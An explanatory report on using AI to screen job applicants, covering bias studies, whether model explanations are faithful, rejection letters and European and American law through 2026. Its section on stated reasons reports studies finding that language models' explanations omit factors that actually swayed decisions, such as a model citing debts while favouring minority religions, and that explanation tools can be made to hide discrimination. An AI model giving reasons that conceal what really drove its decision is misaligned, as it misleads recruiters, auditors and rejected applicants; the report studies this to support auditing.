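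*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how giving reasons before a verdict affects language models' bias. In the study, 18 models screened 4,100 invented résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore. All the résumés for a job had the same qualifications, but most also had details, such as languages and hobbies, that hinted at ethnicity and gender. The models screened the résumés twice, once giving only a verdict or score, and once giving two or three sentences of reasons first.

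| Measure, averaged across 18 models | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best- and worst-treated groups when models compared two résumés (points) | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Gap between best- and worst-treated groups when models scored résumés separately (points) | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Jobs in which a group's résumé got the top score (percent, average of all groups) | 30 | 24 |

The résumés for each job were equally good, so a fair model would have given them all the same score, with no gaps and 100 percent in the last row. Requiring reasons moved all three averages slightly further from these values. But some models became fairer and others less fair, and tests found no statistically significant shift in a consistent direction across models. The results don't show that requiring reasons generally makes bias worse, but they do count against using it as a cure.

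Karvonen and Marks found a larger effect in the other direction. When three leading models of 2025 screened applicants for Meta and answered only yes or no, they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. When the models reasoned first, they showed no measurable bias, but the bias returned when the instructions also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The logistics company has places for exactly 10 percent of its applicants, so it could not count on reasoning to remove bias.

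A company that tests its AI for bias with explanations switched off has not tested the version its recruiters use. It could run the same 400 applications with and without explanations and examine each one whose recommendation changed.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can give reasons that influenced a decision and still omit others that did. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven language models. They had another model suggest facts that might matter, then create two versions of each application that differed in one of those facts. When a fact shifted decisions in a consistent direction, they counted it as a hidden influence if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

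In hiring, five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women, and five had one for candidates whose names or affiliations are associated with Black people. These preferences changed acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose advertisement did not mention languages. Claude Sonnet 4 reached different decisions on two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

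Arcuschin and colleagues point out that some hidden influences may be legitimate criteria that were missing from the model's explanation. Their altered applications may also have differed in more than the intended fact, although the researchers discarded 42 percent of the suggested facts for this reason.

One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned demographic details much more often. It included one race-related detail in 67.5 percent of its responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes added that such a detail was irrelevant. A recruiter who read a similar statement would know that the model had detected the applicant's race, but not whether race had affected its decision.

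Mayne and colleagues found that explanations usually help observers predict a model's decisions, but some are misleading. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most often misleading about education and occupation. Changes in sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and were not hiding social bias.

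The results of the two studies can both hold, because a preference that changes four decisions in 100 hardly affects how well an observer can predict the other 96. Explanations can therefore pass Mayne and colleagues' test and still conceal a bias that would matter to an auditor, a court or the four applicants affected.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a model's explanations made people better at predicting its answers and more confident in their predictions. The added confidence is useful when the explanation is faithful, but it makes a misleading explanation more dangerous.

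Language models can also write their own counterfactuals, and the company should test these by rerunning the file with the suggested change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming changes that actually altered their decisions. Guiding the models with a rationale in the prompt made their counterfactuals more like a person's, but less faithful.

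A calculated explanation can also be misleading. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, reports that researchers have deliberately made common feature importance methods produce innocent-looking explanations for discriminatory models. It concludes that no explanation calculated after the decision can certify that a model is fair. This matters most when the same vendor supplies both the AI and the program that explains it.

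### Choosing an explanation for the task

Feature importance is usually the most useful kind of explanation for catching errors in the data. Suppose the AI misread a date on applicant 217's résumé and turned a four-month gap into a fourteen-month one. A list that includes "employment gap" gives the recruiter a reason to check the dates, whereas the counterfactual mentions only SQL. The list doesn't need numbers for this purpose, so the company could use the simple version that Kalff and Simbeck tested.

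Spotting a biased factor usually takes more than one file. A recruiter may suspect that deducting points for career gaps penalises parents, but an auditor can add up the deductions in all 400 files and compare men with women. The auditor also has to look for facts that reveal traits such as ethnicity, which Tan and colleagues' models could identify almost perfectly from details such as languages, without a candidate's name. If an AI gives only narrative explanations, the auditor should change one fact at a time and rerun the files, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, because the explanations may never mention the biased factor.

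To justify a rejection to a manager or a court, the company needs a reason that is true and relevant to the job. A counterfactual is well suited to showing that the reason is true, since anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. General criteria can show which rules the company meant to apply to everyone, but not why applicant 217 failed. A narrative is the easiest explanation to pass on but the hardest to verify, and experiments have shown that it readily persuades people. To show that a stock analyst needs SQL, the company would also need evidence about the job, such as how often its current analysts use SQL.

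## Should applicants be given explanations?

Employers should usually give rejected applicants a short explanation that someone has checked, although most applicants would need more than that to overturn a wrong decision. A fluent explanation is less dangerous when shown to an applicant than to a recruiter. Applicant 217, for example, isn't deciding whether to approve a recommendation, knows what the résumé says, and has a strong motive to check the company's account of it.

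### What applicants could do with a reason

One argument for giving applicants explanations is that it shows respect for the time they put into applying. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of attitudes to automated decisions, described explanations as a way to show respect, and some simply wanted to know. Others saw no need for an explanation when the reason was obvious. An explanation given out of respect has to be true, even if it doesn't change anything.

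Applicants can also correct mistakes that nobody inside the company would notice. If the AI overlooked SQL on the second page of applicant 217's résumé, the recruiter may never open the file, but the applicant will spot the error if a letter mentions SQL.

Even if the AI made no mistake, an explanation of its decision can help the applicant with the next application. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use "recourse" for guidance that helps someone change a future decision. The guidance has to concern something the applicant can change, so "if you were three years younger" is useless. They also warn that counterfactuals usually treat facts as independent when they are not. For example, if applicant 217 took a six-month full-time SQL course, the fourteen-month employment gap would grow to twenty months, and the AI might deduct more points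 for it.

Advice can also fail because other people follow it. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies selection with a limited number of places, where the cut-off rises as rejected applicants improve. Suppose the same 400 people apply again for 40 places. Thirty of them score above 60 and ten score exactly 60, as before, but 50 of those rejected last time have learned SQL and now also score exactly 60. That leaves 60 people for ten places. If the company draws lots,

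chance of a place = (40 − 30) / 60 = 1/6

Five in six people who followed the letter's advice would be rejected again. Jabbari proposes planning the advice for all rejected applicants together, giving some a higher target and others no recommendation. In experiments on six datasets, this made the advice more likely to work than telling everyone the old cut-off. But the company would then choose which rejected applicants to encourage. It could instead simply warn everyone that the cut-off may rise. SQL might still help applicant 217 with other employers.

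*Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) identifies another risk. In its model, an employer that can make conditional offers may impose a burdensome requirement on people it would otherwise have accepted outright. The logistics company might, for example, start asking borderline applicants to finish an SQL course before their interview. This is a reason to be careful with conditions, but not a reason to avoid telling rejected applicants what went wrong.

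Finally, an explanation can give an applicant grounds to challenge a decision. One participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. Employers tend to expect more disputes if they explain their decisions, but a convincing explanation could also prevent some.

### Objections from employers and vendors

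If the company tells 360 people that SQL matters, some will learn it and others will only add it to their résumés. The objection is weak for SQL because the advertisement already asks for it and a short test would expose anyone who can't use it. It is stronger if the AI rewards something that people can copy without getting better at the job, such as a fashionable phrase. But keeping that criterion secret mainly helps applicants whose coaches have guessed it, so the company would do better to remove it.

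Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, goes further than most supporters of explanation and wants to let rejected applicants test the AI themselves. He argues that a limit of 50 tests would prevent gaming, because an applicant could then try less than 1 percent of the possible combinations of facts. He also points to fair-housing testing in the United States. Since 1968, testers have submitted paired applications that differ only in a trait such as race, and the gaming that critics predicted did not follow.

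The limit does not prevent cheating, because one good change can be enough. In Stewart's invented example, an engineer replaces two older software technologies on her résumé with two newer ones, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.69, above the cut-off of 0.60. Stewart treats this as updated terminology, but the newer technologies are different tools, and the engineer may not know how to use them. An employer that allowed such tests would need another way to check skills.

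Vendors worry about trade secrets. Ordinary rejection letters would not expose them, because a sentence about missing SQL reveals almost nothing about how a model works. A program can also find a counterfactual without looking inside the model. The risk comes from letting applicants run large numbers of tests on the model. If all 360 rejected applicants ran 50 each, the vendor would answer 18,000 queries about one vacancy, and a competitor who collected the answers might be able to build a rough copy of the model. Stewart rates pooled queries as a medium-to-high risk and suggests monitoring for coordinated patterns.

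Written reasons can also become evidence in court, so lawyers may advise employers to say as little as possible. Silence offers limited protection if the pattern of decisions reveals discrimination. The tutoring company iTutorGroup settled an age-discrimination case for $365,000 in 2023. According to Stewart, the American regulator had shown from the results across many applicants that the company's hiring software filtered out older people. Giving a false reason is riskier than silence because it puts a false statement in writing, which is a reason to check explanations before sending them.

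Cost is a more serious objection when there are many applicants. Writing 360 letters at five minutes each would take the recruiter 30 hours, longer than reading all 400 applications. Software can write the letters from the AI's output, in which case most of the cost comes from handling the replies. Stewart cites about 8 million disputes a year among 200 million American consumers with credit records, a rate of 4 percent. Stewart also cites a cost of €15 to €50 for each request for personal data in Europe. If 4 percent of the 360 applicants objected, those 14 people would cost the company at most about €700. But rejected applicants are probably far more likely to object than the average borrower. If half of the 360 did, the bill could reach €9,000 for one vacancy.

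Checking the decisions for bias takes less computation. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that scores each person twice, the second time after changing traits such as sex and race, and facts that stand in for them, to those of the favoured group. The logistics company would need 800 runs. In a test on census income data, reviewing the 5 percent of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55 percent of the people harmed, compared with 6 percent when reviewers chose cases by group membership. Barach did not test the method on hiring data.

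Huang and Grote explain why a full check takes more work. An AI might reject an applicant who would still have failed if only their gender or only their race were different, but would have passed as a white man. With ten yes-or-no traits, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test. Barach avoids testing them all by changing every trait at once, but that can miss biases that cancel out, such as a bonus for women and a penalty for age when the applicant is an older woman.

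The last objection is that reasons may sound personal without reflecting how the decision was made. At the rates Mayne and colleagues found, some of the 360 letters would be highly misleading, and an applicant might spend months learning SQL because of a reason that played no part in the decision. The company can avoid most of this problem by rerunning the applicant's file, basing the letter on the result, and using a language model only for the wording.

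A company that reruns the file can still choose which true explanation to give. Huang and Grote discuss "explanation hacking", in which a decision-maker picks, from many true counterfactuals, the ones that serve its own interests. They imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, but also if he were white. A letter that mentions only the experience is accurate but hides the discrimination. Kenji can discover it only if someone asks the AI whether he would have been hired if he were white.

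### Why an explanation is not yet a challenge

Applicant 217 can learn from an explanation why the company rejected them, but testing whether the rejection was right means challenging it. Stewart describes five barriers to an effective challenge, and explanations remove only the first. The examples show how each barrier might affect applicant 217.

| Barrier | What it would mean for applicant 217 |
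|---|---|
| No reason | The letter says only that the application failed. |
| A reason but no evidence | The letter mentions missing SQL but does not show what the AI read. |
| Evidence but nowhere to take it | Applicant 217 can point to SQL on page two, but the letter came from an address that accepts no replies. |
| A review without standards | A manager rereads the file, but no rule says when the decision must change. |
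| Standards but no remedy | The manager agrees that the AI was wrong, but all 40 interview places have gone. |

To get past the second barrier, applicant 217 would need a copy of what the AI extracted from the résumé to verify the facts. The applicant would also have to be able to compare results, for example by seeing whether the AI advanced other applicants without SQL, and to test the system by changing a fact and seeing what happens to the score.

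Stewart imagines a 58-year-old engineer, Maria, who scores 0.42 and has 30 days to run such tests. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer must then explain why the year should matter. Under Stewart's proposal, applicants can appeal if changing a detail that should not matter to the job reverses the recommendation or moves them more than 15 percentile points in the ranking. He offers these thresholds as illustrations. Removing applicant 217's employment gap would not reverse the recommendation, but it might move the applicant far enough up the ranking that the company would have to justify the deduction under these rules.

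Huang and Grote also propose letting applicants run a limited number of tests. To start a review, the evidence would only have to show a serious possibility of error. In their view, the counterfactuals that help people improve are usually different from those that help people challenge a decision. The first kind changes things applicants can work on, such as SQL, while the second changes things like race or age, which applicants can't alter and the employer shouldn't count. A company that sends only the first kind implies that it is up to the applicant to change.

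Even unlimited tests would not show whether a stock analyst needs SQL. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people who want to contest a decision also need to know the reasoning behind the system, including why the organisation built and used it. For applicant 217, that would include the company's reasons for making SQL so important.

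Stewart supports his argument with 168 legal disputes over automated decisions in employment, credit, housing and other fields. Among resolved cases, claimants who obtained any evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Four of the unsuccessful claimants without evidence had received detailed explanations.

These figures support the argument only weakly. Lawyers prefer cases they can prove, and strong claims are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, as Stewart acknowledges. He coded all the cases himself and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, so his measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. Another table in the paper lists 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11. Some of the employment successes, such as settlements with Uber and Lyft over wages,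 have little to do with selection. The argument's logic is stronger than its data, since nobody can prove that an AI misread a résumé without finding out what it read.

### What job seekers say they want

Job seekers value explanations, but they value having a person review a rejection slightly more. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked them to choose the system from each pair that they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection, or an independent bias audit.

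A computer set each feature at random, so systems with explanations had, on average, the same error rates and other features as systems without them. This let the researchers isolate the effect of the explanation. People chose systems with an explanation about 56 percent of the time and systems without one about 44 percent of the time. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that people would choose a system.

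| Change | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| A person involved, instead of the AI deciding alone | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The 12.8-point figure is an average over people who may care a great deal and people who don't care at all, so it does not mean that 12.8 percent of job seekers want an explanation.

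People valued explanations about as much when a system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30 percent. If they wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were more common. The result fits the argument from respect, but people may also have doubted that an explanation would get a mistake corrected.

The preference for human involvement is a poor guide to what would protect applicants. Having a person decide among those who passed an AI screening raised a system's chances of being preferred by 25.7 points, almost as much as having a person decide on everyone with the AI's suggestions (28.7 points). But under the first arrangement, nobody would read the files of applicants the AI screened out, such as applicant 217.

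Participants were also choosing between descriptions, with no job at stake. The explanation appeared on screen only as "Meaningful explanation", so they could imagine an ideal one, and it took them no time or effort. They had to choose one of the two systems, even if they disliked both. Real applicants can rarely choose how an employer will screen them. Some would accept a system they object to. In the sample, 7.8 percent doubted that employers had the right to use AI in hiring but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

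Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants for real jobs, in which either a recruiter or an AI voice agent conducted the interview and recruiters made all the hiring decisions. When applicants could choose, nearly four in five picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, perhaps because it was convenient. Yet Burleigh (2026), in *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*, reports that many candidates have walked away from an employer that required an AI interview. Having a choice may explain part of the difference. Neither finding shows whether offering explanations would make anyone more likely to apply.

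### When to tell applicants

| Moment | What the company could provide | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before applying | What the system weighs, and whether a person reads every file | Applicants can put SQL on the first page, or decide not to apply | Reveals no mistake in a particular file |
| With the rejection | The reason, and the facts the AI read | Reaches people who would never ask | The company must check 360 reasons |
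| On request | The same, plus a chance to run tests | Costs less | People who don't suspect a mistake won't ask |
| On appeal | Comparisons with other applicants, and the reviewer's own reasons | The most detail goes to the cases in dispute | Comes too late to help anyone decide whether to appeal |

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses submissions from bodies such as Microsoft and an Australian information commissioner, points out that people can challenge a decision only if they know it has been made and can be reviewed. That is a reason not to withhold all explanation until an applicant asks. The company could publish its criteria in the advertisement, send a short reason with every rejection, and provide the tests and comparisons to applicants who ask for more. It would also have to send rejections before it fills all the interview places, or a successful appeal would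 come too late to get the applicant an interview.

Asking for an explanation might also count against an applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a study that used data from applicants who could choose between a human and an AI interviewer. In the researchers' model, when employers used what they learned from that choice, weaker applicants were worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. Requests for explanations could become a similar signal if recruiters saw them in an applicant's record and took them as a sign of trouble. The company can prevent this by hiding the requests from recruiters or by sending every applicant an explanation.

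### Two letters to applicant 217

Advice on rejection letters often concentrates on courtesy. An article from the World Economic Forum (2020) praises a message from the consultancy Accenture that thanks applicants, acknowledges the stress of looking for work, and says that other candidates' backgrounds are "better aligned with the requirements of this role". It is kind, but it gives the applicant nothing to check. A similar letter to applicant 217 might read:

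> Thank you for your interest in our company. We received many strong applications and have decided to proceed with people whose experience is a closer match for our needs. We wish you every success.

A more useful letter would read:

> An AI system gave your application 46 points. The cut-off for an interview was 60, and no recruiter read your application. The system recorded four years in stock control, a fourteen-month gap since your last job, and no SQL. The missing SQL and the gap lowered your score. When we added SQL to a copy of your application, it scored 60. When we removed the gap instead, it scored 53. If any of these facts is wrong, please tell us by 12 March. A manager who can change the decision will then read your application, and we are keeping three interview places open until that date. The cut-off may be higher next time, so learning SQL would not guarantee you an interview.

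Applicant 217 can compare the recorded facts with the résumé, and a reviewer can repeat both runs. In the letter, the company also admits that nobody read the application, which many employers would rather not put in writing. The letter doesn't cover whether another name would have changed the score or why the job needs SQL, so the company would have to answer those questions on request.

### How rejected applicants react

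No published field experiment appears to have tested how giving rejected applicants an AI's reasons affects complaints, new applications or perceived fairness. The closest evidence comes from employers whose staff made the decisions.

Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021), in *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, worked with a temporary staffing company in India that sent rejected applicants one of three text messages at random. The messages described the people selected as "closer matches", described them as "better qualified", or gave no reason. The table shows the percentage who applied for another job through the company within two months.

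| Message | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Closer matches | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Better qualified | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| No reason | 7.3 | 12.9 |

The differences among men were small enough to be due to chance. The higher figure for women was statistically significant, but it represents only about 51 women, compared with 32 and 36 in the other groups. In a separate survey, people found "better qualified" demeaning and the message without a reason vague. Bapna and colleagues later reported in slides that men and women judged the messages alike, so the survey does not explain why only women changed their behaviour.

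The explanation "closer matches" gives a rejected applicant almost no information, and the company assigned it at random, regardless of the real reason for the rejection. It still seems to have encouraged women to apply again. An employer could therefore get more applications by sending a pleasant but false reason, so the number of people who reapply is a poor measure of whether explanations inform them.

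More information can also discourage people. Bohnet, Chai and colleagues, in *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles*, studied 1,386 people rejected in the final round for senior jobs with an Australian public employer. Some received an email saying that fewer than one in five applicants got that far and encouraging them to try again. Among men, the share who reapplied within six months fell from 59.5 to 50.9 percent, and among women it did not change significantly. When a phone call about suitable vacancies followed the email, women's rate rose from 40.0 to 51.9 percent. The message was encouraging and gave no reasons for rejection, so a list of weaknesses might have a quite different effect.

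Research on perceived fairness relies on imagined cases. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which the style of an explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles. A rejected applicant normally sees only one explanation, so employers may gain little perceived fairness by choosing one style over another. They can therefore choose the style that is easiest to check.

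The logistics company could send the useful letter to a random half of its 360 rejected applicants and the polite one to the rest. If only 4 percent objected, that would be about seven people in each half, too few to compare, so the company would have to combine results from many vacancies. It should also count how many objections turn out to be right, because a rise in complaints could mean that applicants were finding existing mistakes by the company, not that the letters had failed.

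## What the law requires, and when

No major European or American law on automated decisions specifies when an evaluator must see an AI's reasons. The laws deal mostly with what applicants receive, and several of the broadest duties had not taken effect by December 2026.

In the European Union, two regulations matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk systems by use, including recruitment, admission to education and credit scoring.

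The United States has no general federal law on the subject. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates reports that companies compile about people. Several states have added their own rules. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers seven areas, including employment, education and lending. California's privacy agency has written regulations for larger for-profit businesses, and Illinois has two laws on AI in hiring. Neither Annex III nor Colorado's list mentions competitive grants, so a programme such as MIT Solve's would probably fall outside both.

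The table lists the main duties in roughly the order in which an applicant would meet them.

| Moment | Law | Who owes what to whom, and by when | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | GDPR, Article 13 | Deployer tells applicants about solely automated decisions and their logic when it collects their data | Yes |
| Before use | Illinois Human Rights Act | Employer gives notice that it uses AI in hiring and similar decisions | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
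| Before use | California privacy regulations | Business tells applicants how the system works and how to opt out | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Before use | Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer tells applicants that it uses AI and how to learn more | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Before use | AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer tells applicants that it uses a high-risk system | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| Evaluation | AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Vendor gives deployer the means to interpret the output, and deployer assigns trained people who can override it | No, from 2 December 2027 |
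| Before rejection | FCRA | Employer gives applicant a copy of any consumer report it relies on | Yes, but its application to AI scores is in dispute |
| After rejection | ECOA | Lender gives applicant specific reasons, normally within 30 days of a complete application | Yes |
| After rejection | Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer describes the AI's role to applicant within 30 days of the decision | No, from 1 January 2027 |
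| On request | GDPR, Article 15 | Deployer explains the logic of a solely automated decision to applicant, normally within one month | Yes |
| On request | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer explains the AI's role and the main elements of the decision to applicant, with no set deadline | Formally since 2 August 2026, but existing systems may be exempt |
| On request | California privacy regulations | Business explains the logic and the result to applicant, normally within 45 days | No, from 1 January 2027 |

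### Notice before use

Since 2020, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has required employers that use AI to analyse recorded interviews to first explain to applicants how the AI works and which general characteristics it evaluates, and to get their consent. In the terms used here, employers must disclose general criteria before the decision. The act wouldn't apply to applicant 217, who sent a résumé and no video.

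The state's newer duty, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, covers more uses of AI but requires employers only to give notice that they use it. It covers recruitment and hiring, but requires notice to "an employee". Read literally, that would exclude most job applicants, though it makes little sense to cover recruitment and then notify only current employees.

In Colorado, a deployer can comply with a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form. The notice must mention the AI and explain how to get more information, but it doesn't have to describe what the AI looks for. California goes further by requiring a business to describe the system's purpose, the categories of personal information that affect its output, and how the business uses that output. Listing the categories as "skills and employment history" might be enough, so applicant 217 still might not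 learn that SQL matters.

California and Colorado both require a conspicuous notice at the start, but Colorado's other rights come after an adverse outcome, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). In California, applicants can act on the notice by opting out. An employer may refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It may also refuse if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many employers will try to use one of these exceptions, since opt-outs would mean reading more files by hand.

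### What evaluators must be able to understand

The AI Act comes closest to giving evaluators a right to explanations. Article 13 requires vendors to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14, on human oversight, as requiring that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (relying too much on a machine), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

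These duties do not clearly require a reason for every recommendation. Article 13 requires information about the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some systems may have little ability to do so. A vendor could argue that a good manual is enough if it describes what a score of 46 means, how often such scores are wrong and for which applicants. The recruiter would then know how to interpret the score, but not that the AI deducted 14 points for missing SQL.

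A vendor that supplies reasons must also help people read them correctly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documents called Explanation Cards as one way to help meet Article 13. People need this help, since most of the human-resources managers whom Kalff and Simbeck tested understood a ranking screen no better after seeing explanations.

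Article 14 also has two aims that can conflict. Reasons may help a recruiter interpret "reject", but in several experiments they made people follow wrong recommendations more often, which is the bias the article warns about. A company could try to serve both aims by having the recruiter judge the file before reading the reasons, but the article doesn't require any particular order.

Colorado has the most specific rule about what a human reviewer must know, but it applies only to reviews that rejected applicants request. The Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" as review by someone who:

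- has authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- has training for the task;
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as the résumé;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, its categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it.

The principal factors resemble the simple version of feature importance, without points. A manager reviewing applicant 217's file would need to be able to see that missing SQL and the employment gap lowered the score. The recruiter who made the first decision isn't entitled to this information. Access can be through a button or a separate page, so the manager could lawfully read the résumé before the factors. The company must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so its obligation could be disputed if 100 of the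 360 rejected applicants ask for one.

In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general published draft rules that, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, would reinforce the independence of the review and the reviewer's authority to override the AI. Having the reviewer judge first would be a sensible way to protect that independence, but the act does not require it.

The law therefore mostly permits the three designs that people disagree about. A company may show reasons with every recommendation or after the evaluator has judged. Withholding reasons from evaluators and keeping them for audits will be riskier in Europe from December 2027, because a recruiter who can't find out anything about how the system reached a score may be unable to interpret it. Letting evaluators click a button to see the reasons would reduce that risk without putting the text on every screen.

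### Reasons after a rejection

The strongest American duty to give reasons dates from the 1970s and applies to credit. If applicant 217 had asked for a loan and been refused, ECOA would have required the lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Your score was 46 and the cut-off was 60" would therefore be insufficient, but "length of employment", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form, could be acceptable.

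The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A lender that had a language model write a plausible reason after the decision would risk breaking the law even if the refusal was sound. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Applicants therefore usually receive a short list, with no counterfactual and no evidence.

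Colorado used to have a similar rule for AI in other fields. Its 2024 AI act, which never took effect, would have required deployers to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The 2026 act replaced it before it began. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the new framework as one of transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It requires the deployer to describe the decision and the AI's role in plain language, explain the applicant's rights, and provide a simple way to request more information. A company could therefore write to applicant 217:

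> We have decided not to interview you. An AI system scored your application, and we used the score to choose whom to interview. You can use the link below to ask for information about the system and your data, correct factual errors, and request a review by a person.

If the link worked and led to clear instructions, this letter would probably satisfy the wording of the statute without mentioning SQL, the gap, the score or the cut-off. An applicant who asked for more would get the name and version of the system, its developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data. The act requires that the manager reviewing the rejection have access to the principal factors, but the applicant need not be told them before deciding whether to request a review.

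If the AI missed the SQL on page two, applicant 217 can use the right to correct data to have that error fixed. The act does not require a company to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant can't use this right to dispute the 46 points or the size of the deduction for the gap. A deployer may also withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant that it has withheld something.

The attorney general's rules could still make the letter more informative. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the August draft sets detailed standards for these disclosures. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) says the rules create more work for employers than the statute suggests. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a 23 September deadline for a revised draft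 and a 26 October hearing. The act requires final rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect, though Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the act.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Applicant 217 could complain about the missing notice but could not sue over it, though existing rights to sue for discrimination remain. A lender's ECOA notice can also serve as the Colorado notice if it meets both sets of requirements, so borrowers in Colorado will often learn more about a refusal than job applicants do.

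### Has the European right to an explanation begun?

The right in *Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act could reach further than any of these. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt, although they are listed in the annex.

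In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council adopted amendments that postponed much of the AI Act. For systems in Annex III, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rules on classifying systems as high-risk, along with Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments did not give it a new date, so it began to apply on the general start date of 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also lists Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, as postponed to December 2027, and treats provisions without a new date as following the original timetable.

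That settles the date, but two other parts of the regulation could still prevent applicant 217 from using the right in December 2026.

The classification rule is one source of doubt about when the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, but Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 defines the systems it covers by reference to Annex III, and that lawmakers would have included the right in their list of postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it.

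The exemption for older systems is the bigger obstacle. Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act applies to "operators", which include deployers, of a high-risk system already on the market before Chapter III starts to apply in December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Suppose the logistics company's vendor first sold its screening system in 2025. On a literal reading, the company would owe applicant 217 nothing under Article 86 in December 2026, and nothing in 2028 either unless the vendor had significantly redesigned the system. The same would be true of any system in use today.

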